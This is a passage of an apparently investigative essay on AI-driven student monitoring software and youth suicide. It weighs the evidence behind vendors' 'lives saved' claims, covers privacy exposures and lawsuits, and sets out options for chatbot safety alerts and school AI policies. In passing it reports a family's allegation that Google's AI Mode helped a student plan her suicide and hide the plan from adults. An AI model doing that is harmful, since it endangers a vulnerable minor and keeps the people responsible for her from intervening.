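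The groups would have to be very large because suicide is rare. Suppose that 6 in 100,000 students would die by suicide in a year (an assumed figure, and probably too high for a group that includes young children) and that monitoring prevents a quarter of those deaths. A study would need about 3.7 million students in each group for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard. No district has that many students, but the monitoring companies do. Gaggle alone monitors about 6 million, according to The Hechinger Report (2025), an education newsroom.

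Comparing one district before and after it adopts monitoring is much easier but much less reliable. GoGuardian (2025) reports that Neosho, Missouri, had no suicides in the four years after it adopted Beacon. The district had previously averaged two student suicides a year, according to The Pitch's *Some Missouri schools use AI, digital tools to prevent suicides*. If the rate had stayed at two a year, the chance of four years without a suicide would be only about 1 in 3,000.

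But districts tend to look for help after their worst years, so the earlier average may overstate the usual rate. If Neosho's long-run rate was one death every two years, the chance of four years without any was about one in seven. The district had also changed other things. Tracy Clements, then its director of counseling, had started a community task force on mental health before the software arrived, and she doesn't give Beacon all the credit.

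### A study of deaths, and what other research covers

*A National Evaluation of GoGuardian Beacon and Youth Suicide Trends*, a 2025 preprint, compares youth suicide rates in 65 counties with sustained use of Beacon and 1,236 control counties from 2018 to 2022. It uses difference-in-differences, a method that subtracts the change in the control counties from the change in the Beacon counties, so that a nationwide rise or fall isn't mistaken for an effect of the software. The two groups had similar rates before the pandemic. In 2021 and 2022, the average rate was 26.4% lower in the Beacon counties, and a significant difference remained after the researchers adjusted for demographics and region.

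A 26% drop in a county's suicide rate would be an enormous effect for a monitoring program. The rate also includes young people whose schools don't use Beacon, so if Beacon schools taught half of a county's young people, the software would have had to prevent more than half of the suicides among those schools' students to lower the rate that much. This is hard to believe, because many students in danger never write about it on a school account.

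More likely, much of the difference has another cause. Districts that buy Beacon and keep paying for it may also have more counselors, and the pandemic affected counties differently. The comparison could also understate Beacon's effect, because some control counties presumably used Gaggle or another competitor.

The abstract says that "causal inferences are limited". GoGuardian (2025) repeats this caution, then tells customers that the findings "strongly suggest" a meaningful role for tools like Beacon. Its footnote begins "We analyzed", which suggests that the company took part in the analysis, so this shouldn't count as independent evidence.

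Research on the national crisis line shows how much such comparisons can mislead. In the ten states where calls increased most, youth suicides were 18.2% below the number researchers at Harvard Medical School had expected, according to the Miami Herald. In the ten states with the lowest uptake, they were 10.6% below it. Someone who looked only at the first group could have credited the crisis line with the whole 18.2%, although the decline was more than half as large where people used the line least. Even the remaining difference may have another cause. Michiko Ueda-Ballmer, a mental health policy researcher, told Scientific American that states with higher uptake may also be investing more in other suicide prevention. The same could be true of counties that buy Beacon.

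Other research mostly describes how schools use monitoring. RAND's *Artificial Intelligence-Based Student Activity Monitoring for Suicide Risk* (2024) is a preliminary examination of how schools run these programs and how people perceive their effects. RAND's researchers found only "scant evidence" of benefits or risks. But according to K-12 Dive, they also heard that monitoring had identified students at imminent risk whom other school programs would have missed.

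O'Daffer and colleagues (2025) analyzed 14 companies' websites, which could show only what the companies advertised. The researchers noted a "dearth of research on efficacy". In 2021, Ellen Yan, who directed Beacon at GoGuardian, told Connecticut Public that there was "honestly not a lot of data at the national level".

### How companies count lives saved

Gaggle announced that it had helped save the lives of 1,408 students in the 2020–21 school year. *Suicide & Self-Harm* (Railton, 2021), a post on the company's blog, explains that Gaggle counted a case if the district reported that a student's life was saved or if the student had written a clear and definitive plan.

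Gaggle could count a case without showing that the student would otherwise have died. At the assumed rate of 6 suicides per 100,000 students, about 310 of the 5.2 million students it then served would have died by suicide in a year. Gaggle's count of 1,408 is more than four times that, so for every case to be a prevented death, students in its districts would have to have been at several times the usual risk. It is much more likely that many of the students it counted were in serious trouble but would have survived the year. Most teenagers who make a plan don't die by suicide, and a friend or parent might have found out anyway.

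The figure would be better described as "serious plans found, or rescues reported", which is still valuable information. If one in twenty of those students would otherwise have died, Gaggle and the schools prevented about 70 deaths in a year, but the count doesn't show whether the fraction is one in twenty or one in two hundred.

The newer figures have the same problem. Gaggle's *2025 Student Safety Report* (2025) gives 1,088 lives saved in 2024–25, along with 26,855 emergency phone calls and 455,348 less urgent alerts. That is about one life saved, by Gaggle's count, for every 25 emergency calls. The count of lives saved was 23% lower than in 2020–21, although Gaggle had more students and reported a 30% increase in events with an imminent risk of suicide. The software and the schools may have saved fewer students, but the count would also fall if fewer districts wrote back to Gaggle or if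 its staff became stricter about what qualifies as a definitive plan.

Rountree (2026), Gaggle's senior director of government relations, told Montana legislators that 5 lives were saved in their state in 2022–23, 8 the next year and 17 the year after. With numbers this small, a few more reports from schools could account for most of the rise.

GoGuardian's count is looser. The company wrote that Beacon had "prevented an estimated 18,623 students from physical harm" since March 2020. According to the footnote, that is the number of at-risk students about whom Beacon notified schools. GoGuardian therefore counted each of these students as protected from harm, even if nobody read the notification or the student was never going to act.

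School officials also find it hard to know what would have happened without an alert. Susan Enfield, then superintendent of Highline Public Schools near Seattle, credited Gaggle with saving some of her students' lives. She said of a seven-year-old who had talked about self-harm, "who knows what might have happened?" Gaggle repeated the remark on its blog and in Gaggle (2021), its reply to questions from US senators.

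### Why rescues don't give a success rate

Even an accurate count of rescues would leave out the students the software missed and those adults questioned for no good reason. A company could advertise ten rescues from each of the two hypothetical districts below.

| | District A | District B |
|---|---|---|
| Students in danger whom an alert helped | 10 | 10 |
| Students in danger whom the software missed | 2 | 40 |
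| Students in no danger whom staff or police questioned | 30 | 900 |
| Share of students in danger whom an alert helped | 83% | 20% |

A school that records how each alert turned out can count the interventions that weren't needed. Missed cases are harder to find, because identifying them usually takes hospital or death records, which a software company doesn't have. Companies also have little commercial reason to look for missed cases. They can use praise from grateful superintendents in their advertising. A family whose child's messages went unflagged may never learn that the software could read them.

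Owasso, Oklahoma, received close to 1,000 Gaggle alerts in 2023–24, including 281 about suicide and 168 about harassment. School officials don't track how well the software works but believe it has saved lives, according to The Hechinger Report. In 2024, a nonbinary student at Owasso High School died by suicide after relentless bullying. Federal investigators later found that the district had responded with "deliberate indifference" to some families' reports of sexual harassment. The district's technology director responded that monitoring is one tool and can't solve bullying on its own. Public information doesn't show whether the software missed anything, but a list of students it helped save would omit this death either way.

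Monitoring software can generate a great many unneeded alerts. The school district in New Franklin, Missouri, has about 400 students and uses a free version of Bark, which has generated hundreds of thousands of alerts since 2022, according to The Pitch. Even 200,000 alerts would be about 500 per student. Jackie Starke, the district's technology consultant, says the program has helped staff find some students who may have considered self-harm, and that the district can't go without it.

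### What counselors say they gained

The best argument for monitoring comes from people who once doubted it. When someone offered Clements a trial version in Neosho, she replied that she had real work to do. Within weeks, she received an alert about a student's search. She couldn't reach the parents, so she drove to the house and saw that the danger was immediate. She arranged help for the student and cried all the way home.

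Counselors usually identify struggling students by noticing a change in behavior or hearing from a worried teacher. Clements was most surprised that the Beacon software also found successful, sociable students who were good at hiding their problems. It found them before any signs showed, because "kids are more honest with Google". Emma was such a student, according to her family.

A counselor in Vancouver, Washington, who spoke anonymously to the investigation's reporters, receives three or four Gaggle alerts a month. In about half of those cases, the district contacts the parents immediately, and often the family didn't know about the problem. Chele Pierce, a counselor at a Vancouver high school, values even the less serious alerts because they let her meet students she doesn't know.

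A student can also deliberately use the software to reach staff. Enfield described a middle school student, possibly a victim of trafficking, who wrote messages knowing that a staff member would read them. Enfield took this as a request for help.

These accounts are credible evidence that monitoring reaches some students adults would otherwise have overlooked, because they come from counselors who saw the students, not from sales staff. They don't show how often this happens, and a counselor naturally remembers driving to a student's house better than a false alarm. But a school board can think the software worthwhile without proof of a 26% drop in deaths. Vancouver's contract cost $328,036 for three school years, or about $5 per student per year. Most parents would consider that money well spent if it led to one rescue like the one Clements described.

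For the same money, Vancouver could have employed roughly one extra counselor. One person can't read the writing of about 22,000 students, so the software is clearly better for searching. But somebody still has to talk to the students it flags. Benjamin Boudreaux, a coauthor of the RAND study, told the reporters that more alerts won't improve suicide prevention in a school that has too few counselors.

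In 2021, the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, went further and advised schools not to use self-harm monitoring unless they already had strong mental health services (Herold, 2021, *Privacy Group Cautions Schools on Technology That Flags Children at Risk*). GoGuardian called the recommendations "thoughtful". Gaggle's chief executive, Jeff Patterson, replied that adults have a legal obligation to keep children safe at school, both online and in person.

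Keith Herman, an educational psychologist at the University of Missouri, helped develop an alternative that starts with a survey of students and offers support to those who seem to be struggling. It might reach a student months before she writes anything alarming. But it depends on honest answers, and a student who is hiding her distress may not give them.

### Vancouver's exposed records

Monitoring also collects students' most private writing, and the Vancouver school district accidentally gave reporters almost 3,500 unredacted student documents. Claire Bryan and Sharon Lurye, reporting for The Seattle Times and the Associated Press, had asked the district what kinds of writing set off Gaggle's alerts. Gaggle stored a screenshot of each flagged text, and officials sent the reporters links without realizing that anyone with a link could open the screenshots.

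Students had written about depression, heartbreak, addiction, bullying and eating disorders. The files included poems, college essays and role-play with AI chatbots. They had no password protection and still had the students' names on them.

At least six students had written about being gay or transgender or about struggling with gender dysphoria, and the screenshots may have revealed this to school officials. One student had described racist bullying and slurs against transgender people in an online survey. The software scanned the answer even though the survey's unknown author had promised to keep answers confidential.

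The district apologized for releasing the records but said it still needed Gaggle to protect students. Gaggle changed its system so that screenshots require a login after 72 hours. The company said it had already been working on this change. It said links have to open without a login at first because emergency contacts often get alerts on their phones late at night.

That is a reasonable defense of leaving the links open for the first 72 hours. A login screen could easily delay a tired counselor by several minutes, and in a case like Emma's those minutes could matter. But the same defense doesn't justify leaving links to old alerts open, because a counselor doesn't need quick access to a poem from last year.

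Students can lose their privacy even when the monitoring system works as designed, without an accidental exposure of records like Vancouver's. During a 2021 trial of Gaggle in Durham, North Carolina, surveys showed that most staff found it helpful. Then an LGBTQ advocate told the school board that a self-harm alert had led to a student being outed to an unsupportive family. In another case, a teacher who didn't know about the trial promised confidentiality for an assignment on mental health, and Gaggle alerted officials to something private that a student had disclosed in it. The board voted in 2023 to stop using Gaggle, after deciding that the risk of outing students and damaging their trust in adults was too high.

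These cases are especially difficult because the alert about self-harm may well have been correct. Staff would have had good reason to call the parents, but telling them what the student had written could have put the student in a different kind of danger. A counselor can usually tell parents that their child is at risk of suicide without repeating everything the child wrote. Before the first alert, the school should decide how much staff will tell parents, because a frightened staff member may otherwise forward a screenshot.

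According to The Pitch, Gaggle said in early 2023 that it would no longer flag students for using words such as "gay" and "lesbian". This should prevent some needless exposure, but a student who writes about both suicide and being gay will still trigger an alert.

### The Lawrence lawsuit

In Lawrence, Kansas, students are challenging the monitoring itself. School district officials there judged roughly 800 of Gaggle's alerts to be nonissues.

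According to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, administrators called in nearly a whole class because the monitoring software Gaggle had labeled some of the students' pictures as nudity. The students all said that their photos contained none. Nobody could check this, because the software had removed the pictures from the students' school accounts and even administrators couldn't see what it had flagged.

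The district later exempted student journalists, but in August 2025, nine current and former students of the city's two high schools sued in federal court. They argue that the district's scanning of their files violates the First Amendment, which protects speech and the press, and the Fourth, which forbids unreasonable searches.

That fall the district replaced Gaggle with ManagedMethods, a similar product, without an announcement or a school board vote. The public learned of the change only when the district's lawyers cited it as a reason to dismiss the case, according to The Lawrence Times' *Lawrence school district must answer record requests from plaintiffs*. On October 30, the students requested records about the switch under the Kansas Open Records Act. The district estimated that the requests might cover about 10,000 documents and wanted nearly $13,000 for the work, so the students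 offered to narrow them. By the following spring the district had not produced any records.

Judge Kathryn Vratil made her first major rulings in April 2026, and both sides won something.

| Date | Ruling |
|---|---|
| April 2026 | The First and Fourth Amendment claims continue against the district |
| April 2026 | The change to ManagedMethods doesn't end the case |
| April 2026 | The school board and two high school administrators are no longer defendants |
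| April 2026 | Students who have graduated can't ask the court to stop the monitoring, because it no longer affects them |
| April 2026 | The district violated the open records law and must respond to the requests |
| June 2026 | The district didn't act in good faith over the records |
| July 27, 2026 | The district must pay the students $112,425 in attorney fees and $1,055 in costs |

The decision about ManagedMethods probably matters most for other schools. Vratil wrote that, apart from changing vendors, the defendants "have not ceased or altered their challenged behavior". If she had ruled the other way, a district could have escaped a lawsuit over monitoring by switching to a similar program from another vendor.

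The district says it continued with similar software to comply with laws such as the Children's Internet Protection Act, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Federal judge finds Lawrence school district violated open records law* (2026). That act doesn't require schools to track individual students. The high school's principal, one of the dismissed administrators, had also been accused of telling the school newspaper not to cover the lawsuit. He declared that its journalists were free to report on anything.

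The fees were for the dispute over records and have no bearing on whether the monitoring is legal. The constitutional claims were still pending at the end of July 2026, when the Lawrence Journal-World's *Lawrence school district has to pay student plaintiffs $113,000 in attorney fees* (2026) described the lawsuit as ongoing.

The Fourth Amendment claim is hard to predict. The Supreme Court lets public schools search a student without a warrant if they have reasonable suspicion, and it has upheld drug testing of student athletes without any suspicion. The district can argue that scanning for signs of suicide serves an even more urgent purpose, and that the school provides the accounts it scans. The students can answer that a drug test reveals one fact on one day, whereas the software scans everything they write, at any hour. A ruling for the students could force districts to limit what they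 scan, or when, without banning monitoring altogether.

### Trust, discipline and the police

Students who know about monitoring may stop writing honestly where the software can scan their text. Zoe Reiland, a student in Owasso, was so alarmed to learn about Gaggle that she stopped searching for anything personal on her Chromebook, even questions about her period. "I was too scared to be curious," she told the reporters. Her father learned about the software only when he asked whether she could use her own laptop at school, which the district refused to allow.

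Patterson answers that a school computer isn't the place for unlimited self-exploration, and that a school could be liable if a student made a threat there. He has a point about liability, but this kind of caution makes the software less useful for its main purpose. The anonymous Vancouver counselor said students "find a workaround once they know they are getting flagged", and the software can't monitor those who move to their own phones. Students who own no other device, or who like Emma can reach a chatbot only on the school's laptop, have less choice. Monitoring therefore exposes the most about students who have the least privacy elsewhere, which is unfair to them but may also make schools more likely to notice when they are in danger.

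In a 2021 survey by the Center for Democracy and Technology, a nonprofit that studies digital rights, six in ten students said they felt uncomfortable expressing their true thoughts online if they knew someone was monitoring them. *Attitudes Toward School-Based Surveillance of Adolescents' Social Media Activity* (Burke, Triplett and colleagues, 2024) cites this result and reports a separate survey from October 2019, in which 529 people rated their support for schools monitoring students' social media on a scale from 1 to 7. Parents and teachers averaged 4.9, administrators 4.8, and young adults aged 18 to 22 averaged 3.8. Heterosexual respondents averaged 4.6, and all others averaged 4.0.

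So the adults who choose the software like it more than recent students do. The gap might be different for monitoring of school accounts, since the survey covered public social media posts and was done before school laptops became common in students' homes during the pandemic.

The Center for Democracy and Technology's 2024 survey, which The Pitch summarizes, found more trouble among LGBTQ students:

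| Survey result | LGBTQ students | Other students |
|---|---|---|
| Got in trouble over flagged activity, or know someone who did | 55% | 41% |
| The software outed them, or someone they know | 18% | Not reported |

If software outed one student in a school, dozens of others could truthfully say they knew someone it had happened to, so the 18% doesn't mean that software outed nearly a fifth of LGBTQ students. The gap in the first row is more informative because both groups answered the same question, though LGBTQ students may also know more people whom the software flagged.

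Students with disabilities who had a formal support plan were somewhat more likely than others to get in trouble for how they responded to staff after a flag (33% compared with 27%). A student in crisis who swears at an assistant principal could be punished when she needs a counselor. Among parents, 42% wanted to be able to opt their child out of AI used for safety, and 81% thought it was important for schools to ask for their views. In Neosho, few parents came to the information meeting, and parents agreed to the monitoring by signing the laptop form.

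The center also found that 44% of teachers knew of at least one student at their school whom police had contacted because of flagged behavior, WHYY reports. In Baltimore, police responded to Beacon's alerts when school staff weren't available. The 44% is a share of teachers, not students, so one police visit in a large school could account for many of the answers. It also combines alerts about suicide with alerts about violence, where police may have been the right people to call. The Polk County figures described earlier are more useful for judging how often an alert ends in an involuntary examination.

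These published figures cover police but not immigration authorities. A student with an undocumented parent might reasonably fear that a police visit could draw immigration officers' attention to her family, and that fear alone could keep her from writing anything that might trigger an alert.

### The fight over what schools monitor

Parents can't easily judge any of this if they don't know what the software looks for. In 2025, the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free speech organization at Columbia University, sued for records from the Grapevine-Colleyville school district in Texas to learn which keywords and websites the district monitors or blocks. The institute's attorney, Jennifer Jones, argues that a district can customize these lists, so a tool bought to prevent suicide could also flag research on sexual orientation or block websites about race. She cites records that EFF obtained,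 in which software flagged visits to pages with the text of Genesis and *Romeo and Juliet*.

The district claims that the network security exception in the state's public records law covers all of this information. Its worry about blocked websites is reasonable because a full list might help students look for gaps. Publishing every keyword could also teach students which words to avoid. But neither concern justifies withholding everything. The district could publish the categories it monitors, the number of alerts in each, the number of alerts that staff judged harmless and the number that led to a police visit, without helping anyone get around the software.

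Lightspeed Systems, one of the companies Jones names, replied that it combines AI with trained human reviewers to limit false alerts and shares only the minimum data with the staff who need it. It also said it trains its AI to look for distress rather than "bad words or flirting". A parent in Grapevine can't check these claims against the district's settings unless the district releases them.

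## Alerts from the AI company and switching AI off in schools

School monitoring software collects a lot of private writing, but it probably couldn't read the AI Mode chats where her family says Emma's crisis developed. Google's systems processed all of those messages. The company could have used them to warn her parents or her school, or let the school's software scan them. The school could also have tried to switch the AI off.

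| Approach | Who learns of the danger first | What it needs on a school account |
|---|---|---|
| Google warns the parents | A parent | Contact details for the parents |
| Google warns the school | Whoever is on the school's list | A current list that also works at night |
| Google opens the chats to the school's tools | The monitoring company or school staff | A connection between AI Mode and the software |
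| The school switches the AI off | Nobody, because there are no chats | A way to block AI Mode and keep a usable search engine |

### Warning the parents

OpenAI introduced parental notifications for ChatGPT in September 2025, a month after Adam Raine's parents sued the company. The notifications work only if a parent and teenager have linked their accounts. If OpenAI's software detects signs that the teenager may be thinking about self-harm, a small team of trained reviewers looks at the case. If the reviewers see signs of acute distress, the company contacts the parent by email, text message and an alert on the parent's phone. Parents can't read the chats, and OpenAI says it shares only what parents need to keep the child safe. The company accepted from the start that some warnings would be false alarms.

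There is little evidence on how well the notifications work. Geoffrey Fowler, a Washington Post columnist, tested them soon after the launch and waited about 24 hours for one to arrive. This was only one journalist's test, and OpenAI may have become faster since. A day's delay would have made a warning useless on the evening of March 17, but it would hardly have mattered in February.

For Emma, the linking would have been a bigger problem than the delay. Her parents didn't know until that week that she had access to Gemini, so they would have had no reason to sign up for warnings about it. Notifications that parents have to set up mostly protect children whose parents already know about the chatbot, so on school accounts they would have to be on by default.

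Google would then need to know who the parents are. Google Classroom, its program for assignments, has for years let schools invite parents to receive email summaries of a child's missing work, and Google could send a safety warning to the same addresses. But email is too slow for an emergency, so the school would also have to supply phone numbers.

It's unclear when a system like OpenAI's would have sent a warning about Emma. Her message that she was probably severely depressed and that nobody knew might not have counted as acute distress. But when she told the AI that she was planning her funeral, a competent reviewer should have contacted her parents immediately. The date of that message isn't public, but she started the "Funeral" document on February 13, so the warning could have come as much as a month before her school's software flagged anything.

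As with school alerts, the main argument against alerting parents directly is that some homes aren't safe, and a reviewer at an AI company has only the chats to judge from. Withholding the text of the chats, as OpenAI does, reduces the risk to the child but doesn't remove it, since a frightened parent will demand an explanation from the child.

Google may be building something similar. Schenck (2026), in *Gemini prepares to let parents know when kids discuss self-harm*, reported on November 6 that a new version of the Google app for Android contained text for a banner headed "Safety notifications are on". The banner would tell a child that a parent will be notified if Gemini detects chats about self-harm. Only the child's side of the feature was in the code, and it wasn't working yet. Companies sometimes abandon features at this stage.

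Even if Google launches the notices, they might not cover a student like Emma. The text refers to Gemini but doesn't mention AI Mode or school accounts. Google's existing parental controls for Gemini work through Family Link, which parents use to supervise a child's personal Google account, while schools manage school accounts. The first version would therefore most likely cover children using their own accounts at home and leave out AI Mode on a school Chromebook.

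### Whether announced alerts make teenagers hide their distress

Schenck worries that telling children about the notices could have a "chilling effect", so that they stop mentioning their problems to the chatbot and their parents learn even less. The worry is reasonable, because the anonymous counselor in Vancouver, Washington, had already seen students find workarounds once they knew Gaggle was flagging them. Teenagers can also avoid a parental notice just by opening a different chatbot.

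Secret alerts would probably catch more students at first. But they would stay secret only until the first few parents confronted their children, and students would then have good reason to distrust every adult and program at the school. Counselors have dealt with the same problem for decades by telling students at the outset that conversations are private unless someone is in danger, and many students still talk to them. Some students write things because they know an adult will read them, as the middle school student in Highline did.

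The harm from a chilling effect also depends on how the chatbot responds to what teenagers tell it. Driving troubled teenagers away does harm if the chatbot reliably persuades them to talk to an adult. But Emma's family alleges that it helped her plan her suicide and hide the plan. If so, a banner that stopped her from confiding in it might have been the most useful part of the system, even if no notice ever went out. If something other than the chatbot caused her illness, she could still have been just as ill and said less about it.

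On balance, Google should announce the notices. Nobody seems to have measured how many students would stop mentioning self-harm as a result, but a company that launches the notices could find out fairly easily by comparing how often teenagers mention it before and after the banner appears. A drop could mean that students are less distressed or that they are hiding it more, but a sharp drop on the first day would almost certainly mean they are hiding it.

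### Alongside, a chatbot that alerts the school

Alongside is a wellness chatbot that schools buy for students in grades 4 to 12, and it alerts school staff itself. *The Alongside Digital Wellness Program for Youth* describes how the system worked in the first half of 2024:

1. A machine learning program screens everything a student types for signs of self-harm, suicidal or homicidal thoughts, abuse or harassment.
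2. If it detects a possible risk, the chatbot asks the student whether it is right to think that they are in serious danger.
3. A student who answers yes chooses what is happening: thoughts of hurting themselves, thoughts of hurting someone else, fear that someone will hurt them, or another person who needs help.
4. For a severe problem, the chatbot gives a questionnaire about how serious it is, refers the student to a crisis line and helps write a safety plan.
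5. Meanwhile, the system automatically sends school staff an email and a text message with the worrying message and the student's answers. Staff can look them up again later on a dashboard.
6. If the student answers no, a member of Alongside's clinical team reads the chat within 24 hours to check that the alarm really was false.

The sixth step matters most for a student who denies being in danger, as Emma might have. In February, a clinician who read her chats a day late would still have been weeks ahead of the school's software.

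Alongside also detects danger through a short questionnaire about distress, which students fill in when they register and again later. If a student reports having thought about self-harm, the program matches the anonymous user number to a name and notifies the school in real time, even if the student never brought the subject up in a chat.

Students know from the start that their chats are confidential unless they express a risk of harm or report abuse or harassment. The school's counseling team attends a 45-minute orientation before the launch, and the school decides how to get parents' consent. In the evaluation, five schools in Texas and New Mexico wrote to all parents and let them opt out, and no parent did.

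Google could not simply copy this. The 2024 version of Alongside used more than 120 chat modules on common student problems, and generative AI supplied only sympathetic remarks to make the chats more personal. AI Mode answers questions about anything, so its software would have to distinguish a student in danger from one writing about *Hamlet* across a huge number of conversations.

The evidence for Alongside is also limited. Distress had fallen slightly among the 43 students who answered the questionnaire again after a month, but there was no clear fall among the 85 who answered after three months. The study had no comparison group, and some of its researchers work for Alongside. It didn't measure how many alerts were correct, how quickly staff responded or how many students in danger the system missed.

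A school version of AI Mode could use the same basic arrangement. The school would name its safety contacts in Google's admin console, and Google's reviewers would phone them about urgent cases. The school could then call the parents, using records that Google doesn't have.

The number of alerts would be a problem. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. At that rate, a district where 10,000 students used AI Mode every week would have about 15 such students a week. Many would be the same students from one week to the next, and the rate among children doing homework may be lower. A district with two or three counselors per school could handle 15 cases a week much more easily than Google could review the cases from every school that uses its products.

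According to the lawyers, the school left a former counselor on its monitoring software's alert list for nine months, which nearly made the software fail. The school could easily have made the same mistake with a second list for alerts from Google. A warning from Google would have been much more reliable if it had gone to the school and Emma's parents at the same time, at least when she was at home in the evening.

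Finally, an alert in one product may just push students toward another. A girl who knows that Alongside will send her counselor an alert about a suicide plan can use AI Mode instead, if the school hasn't blocked it.

### Letting the school's software read the chats

Google could instead give monitoring companies a direct connection to AI Mode chats, like the one they already have to Google Docs. GoGuardian can now capture some AI Mode chats through the browser, but a direct connection wouldn't depend on the right Chrome settings.

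This would probably have changed more for Emma than any notice her parents had to sign up for. The program that flagged her document could have checked her messages from December onward, including the one about her funeral. The alerts would have gone to the same list of people. If the former counselor was the only person on it, the outcome would still have depended on that person's conscience, but the counselor did act in March and would probably have done the same in February.

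Students would lose a lot of privacy. Emma was exchanging thousands of messages a month by March, and a connection like this would have copied all of them to another company, along with the chats of every student who was in no danger. Students tell chatbots things that they would never put in an essay. In Vancouver, the district accidentally released almost 3,500 student documents, and a leak of chats could be far worse. Staff would also be tempted to use the archive for discipline.

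Google could avoid much of this by sending the school's software only the passages its systems had flagged, with enough of the surrounding conversation for a reviewer to judge them. The school would then depend on Google's judgment about what to flag. I'd still prefer that to copying everything, as long as an outside group tests how many dangerous chats Google misses.

### What California's law requires

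EdTech Law Center lists one of Emma's claims under California's Companion Chatbot Law, which took effect on January 1, 2026. The version the legislature passed in 2025 bars a company from letting a companion chatbot talk to users unless it has a protocol for preventing the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm. The protocol must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, such as a hotline, and the company must publish the details on its website.

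If the company knows a user is a minor, it must also tell the user they are talking to an AI and, during continuing conversations, remind them at least every three hours to take a break. From July 2027, companies must report to the state each year how many crisis referrals they made.

The law doesn't require a company to alert a parent, a school or anyone else. If Google had complied with every provision, Emma might have seen a hotline number and a reminder to take a break, but her parents would still have known nothing. The law's requirements are closer to the safeguards Google says AI Mode already has than to the alert the family says was missing.

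Google could argue that AI Mode isn't a companion chatbot. The law defines one as an AI system that gives adaptive, humanlike responses and can meet a user's social needs, including by sustaining a relationship across multiple interactions. It excludes bots that companies use only for purposes such as customer service, productivity or technical assistance. A search tool doesn't sound like a companion, but Google's best argument may be that school accounts for minors probably kept no history of AI Mode chats that winter, so the system may have had no memory of Emma from one conversation to the next.

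The family can answer that the definition depends on what a system can do, not on what its maker calls it. Thousands of messages a month about her state of mind look more like a relationship than searching. If she kept returning to the same long conversation, her earlier messages were part of the model's input, regardless of what the account stored. The family's argument seems a little stronger on the facts, but the statute is new and a court could easily disagree.

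Even if the law covers AI Mode, the family has other obstacles. Google can argue that the law required it to maintain a protocol, not to guarantee that every reply was safe. Emma lives in North Carolina, so a judge may have to decide whether a California statute protects her. Her chats from December 2025 came before the law took effect. But Google would have more trouble denying that it knew she was a minor, because it treats school students as minors by default.

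The law lets an injured person sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. With thousands of messages, the damages could depend heavily on what counts as one violation.

### Google's new policy for schools

The fourth approach, switching the AI off, became a national fight in the same week that Emma's parents sued. On November 3, Google's vice president for education announced in *Designing responsible AI for learning* (Phillips, 2026) that the company would turn off Gemini, Gemini Notebook, Gemini in Classroom and Search itself for K-12 students until a school's administrators turned them on. Gemini Notebook is a research tool that answers questions about documents a student provides. A school that turns Search back on has to accept the AI features in it.

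The change is due in early 2027. AFP's *Google To Turn off its AI Tools For School Children By Default* (2026) reports that it will apply worldwide, starting in the United States, but that Google hadn't set a date. Students at a school that refuses will see a message that Search isn't available.

The announcement is more likely a response to events since the summer than to the lawsuit, because a company needs more than a few days to prepare a change like this. In August, many parents and educators had objected when Google turned Gemini on for large numbers of schoolchildren, according to ABC News' *Google will cut off search access for students* (2026), an Associated Press report. Education Week reported that Google had defended that step by pointing out that it had announced the plan in June and that districts could turn Gemini off at any time. In September, New York and Los Angeles, the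 country's two largest school districts, banned student use of generative AI for a year.

Google gives a technical reason for tying Search to AI. Phillips told The New York Times that "Search and AI are deeply integrated" (McNeal, 2026, *Google is making it harder for schools to say no to AI*). Google also says the policy gives schools "more choice, not less", because administrators will be able to decide on each product (Rogelberg, 2026, *‘America’s youth are now nothing more than a business opportunity’*).

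The new default is an improvement because a school that does nothing will no longer expose students to AI Mode by accident. The technical reason, however, is weaker than it sounds. AI has long helped to rank ordinary search results, and Google may well be unable to remove that. But parents and schools are objecting to the written summaries and the chatbot, which appear on the screen as separate features, and Google could surely build a version of the page without them.

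Critics think the motive is commercial. Josh Golin of Fairplay, which opposes advertising to children, called it a way to "strong-arm schools", according to Love. New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, also accused Google of pressuring schools, according to CBS News' *Google to end search access for schools that block its AI tools*. Three Democratic members of Congress, Greg Casar, Becca Balint and Pramila Jayapal, asked the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission to investigate. They wrote that Google appeared to be using its dominance in search to get ahead of competitors that sell AI tutoring.

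Their letter also criticizes Guided Learning, a feature meant to coach students through a problem instead of answering it for them. *How Will Google's New AI Search Policy Affect Schools?* (Ross, 2026) reports that Google is adding the feature to Classroom and testing similar ones in Search. Coaching might help with algebra homework, but it wouldn't by itself make AI Mode safer for a student who moves on from homework to other topics.

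### Los Angeles, and what a block would have done for Emma

Los Angeles has shown that a district can block much of this without Google's help. Its schools disabled AI Mode on students' devices at the start of the school year, according to Jack Kelanic, the district's chief information officer, quoted by the Associated Press. Teachers and other staff kept access. In November the district also disabled AI Overviews on school devices, reportedly with another company's app, according to *How are schools responding to Google’s AI Search controversy?* (Merod, 2026).

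PBS News' *As Google threatens to cut schools' search access, Los Angeles blocks AI* (2026) reports that the district, which has half a million students, made no formal announcement about the summaries, and that a leader of the local parents' group Schools Beyond Screens said the change surprised parents and students. School board member Kelly Gonez called Google's policy a "very cynical effort" to hold districts hostage, according to Merod.

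These blocks may not last, because Google could change its pages so that an outside app no longer works, or treat a school that hides the AI as one that has refused it. *As Google threatens to cut schools' search access, Los Angeles blocks AI* (Ortutay, Gecker and Mumphrey, 2026) reports that districts are considering dropping Google's products entirely unless the company offers a permanent way around the AI.

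Of the four approaches, only blocking AI Mode could have prevented the chats rather than just revealed them. Emma's parents say the school Chromebook was her only way to reach Gemini, so with AI Mode blocked there, she couldn't have sent it thousands of messages a month. If the chats caused the crisis, as the family claims, blocking AI Mode might have prevented it. If she was becoming ill for another reason, the block would have removed something that allegedly made her worse, but she would still have needed an adult to notice that she was ill.

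Google's new policy might not have helped Emma. Her school had already blocked the Gemini app but left Search open, presumably because students needed it for schoolwork. Administrators can still make that choice under the new policy, and Search will still come with AI Mode. A school that wants ordinary search results without a chatbot would be in the same position as Emma's, although someone would have had to change a setting first.

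A school can also stop using Google Search. As Ross points out, other search tools exist, but districts have to check each one's AI features, its privacy practices and whether it works with their other systems. Several of Google's competitors have built chatbots into their own search pages, so a hurried switch could replace one AI with another. Moving half a million students to a new search tool is also much harder than moving a few hundred.

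A nightly curfew on school laptops would be a less drastic, partial measure. In its replies to the critics, Google says that schools can set "digital curfews". Emma's chats often ran late into the night, and a curfew on her Chromebook would have ended those sessions if the school had that control at the time. She could still have chatted in the afternoons. A curfew might also keep a student with a part-time job from finishing an essay at 11 p.m., but most parents of a seventh grader would probably accept that restriction.

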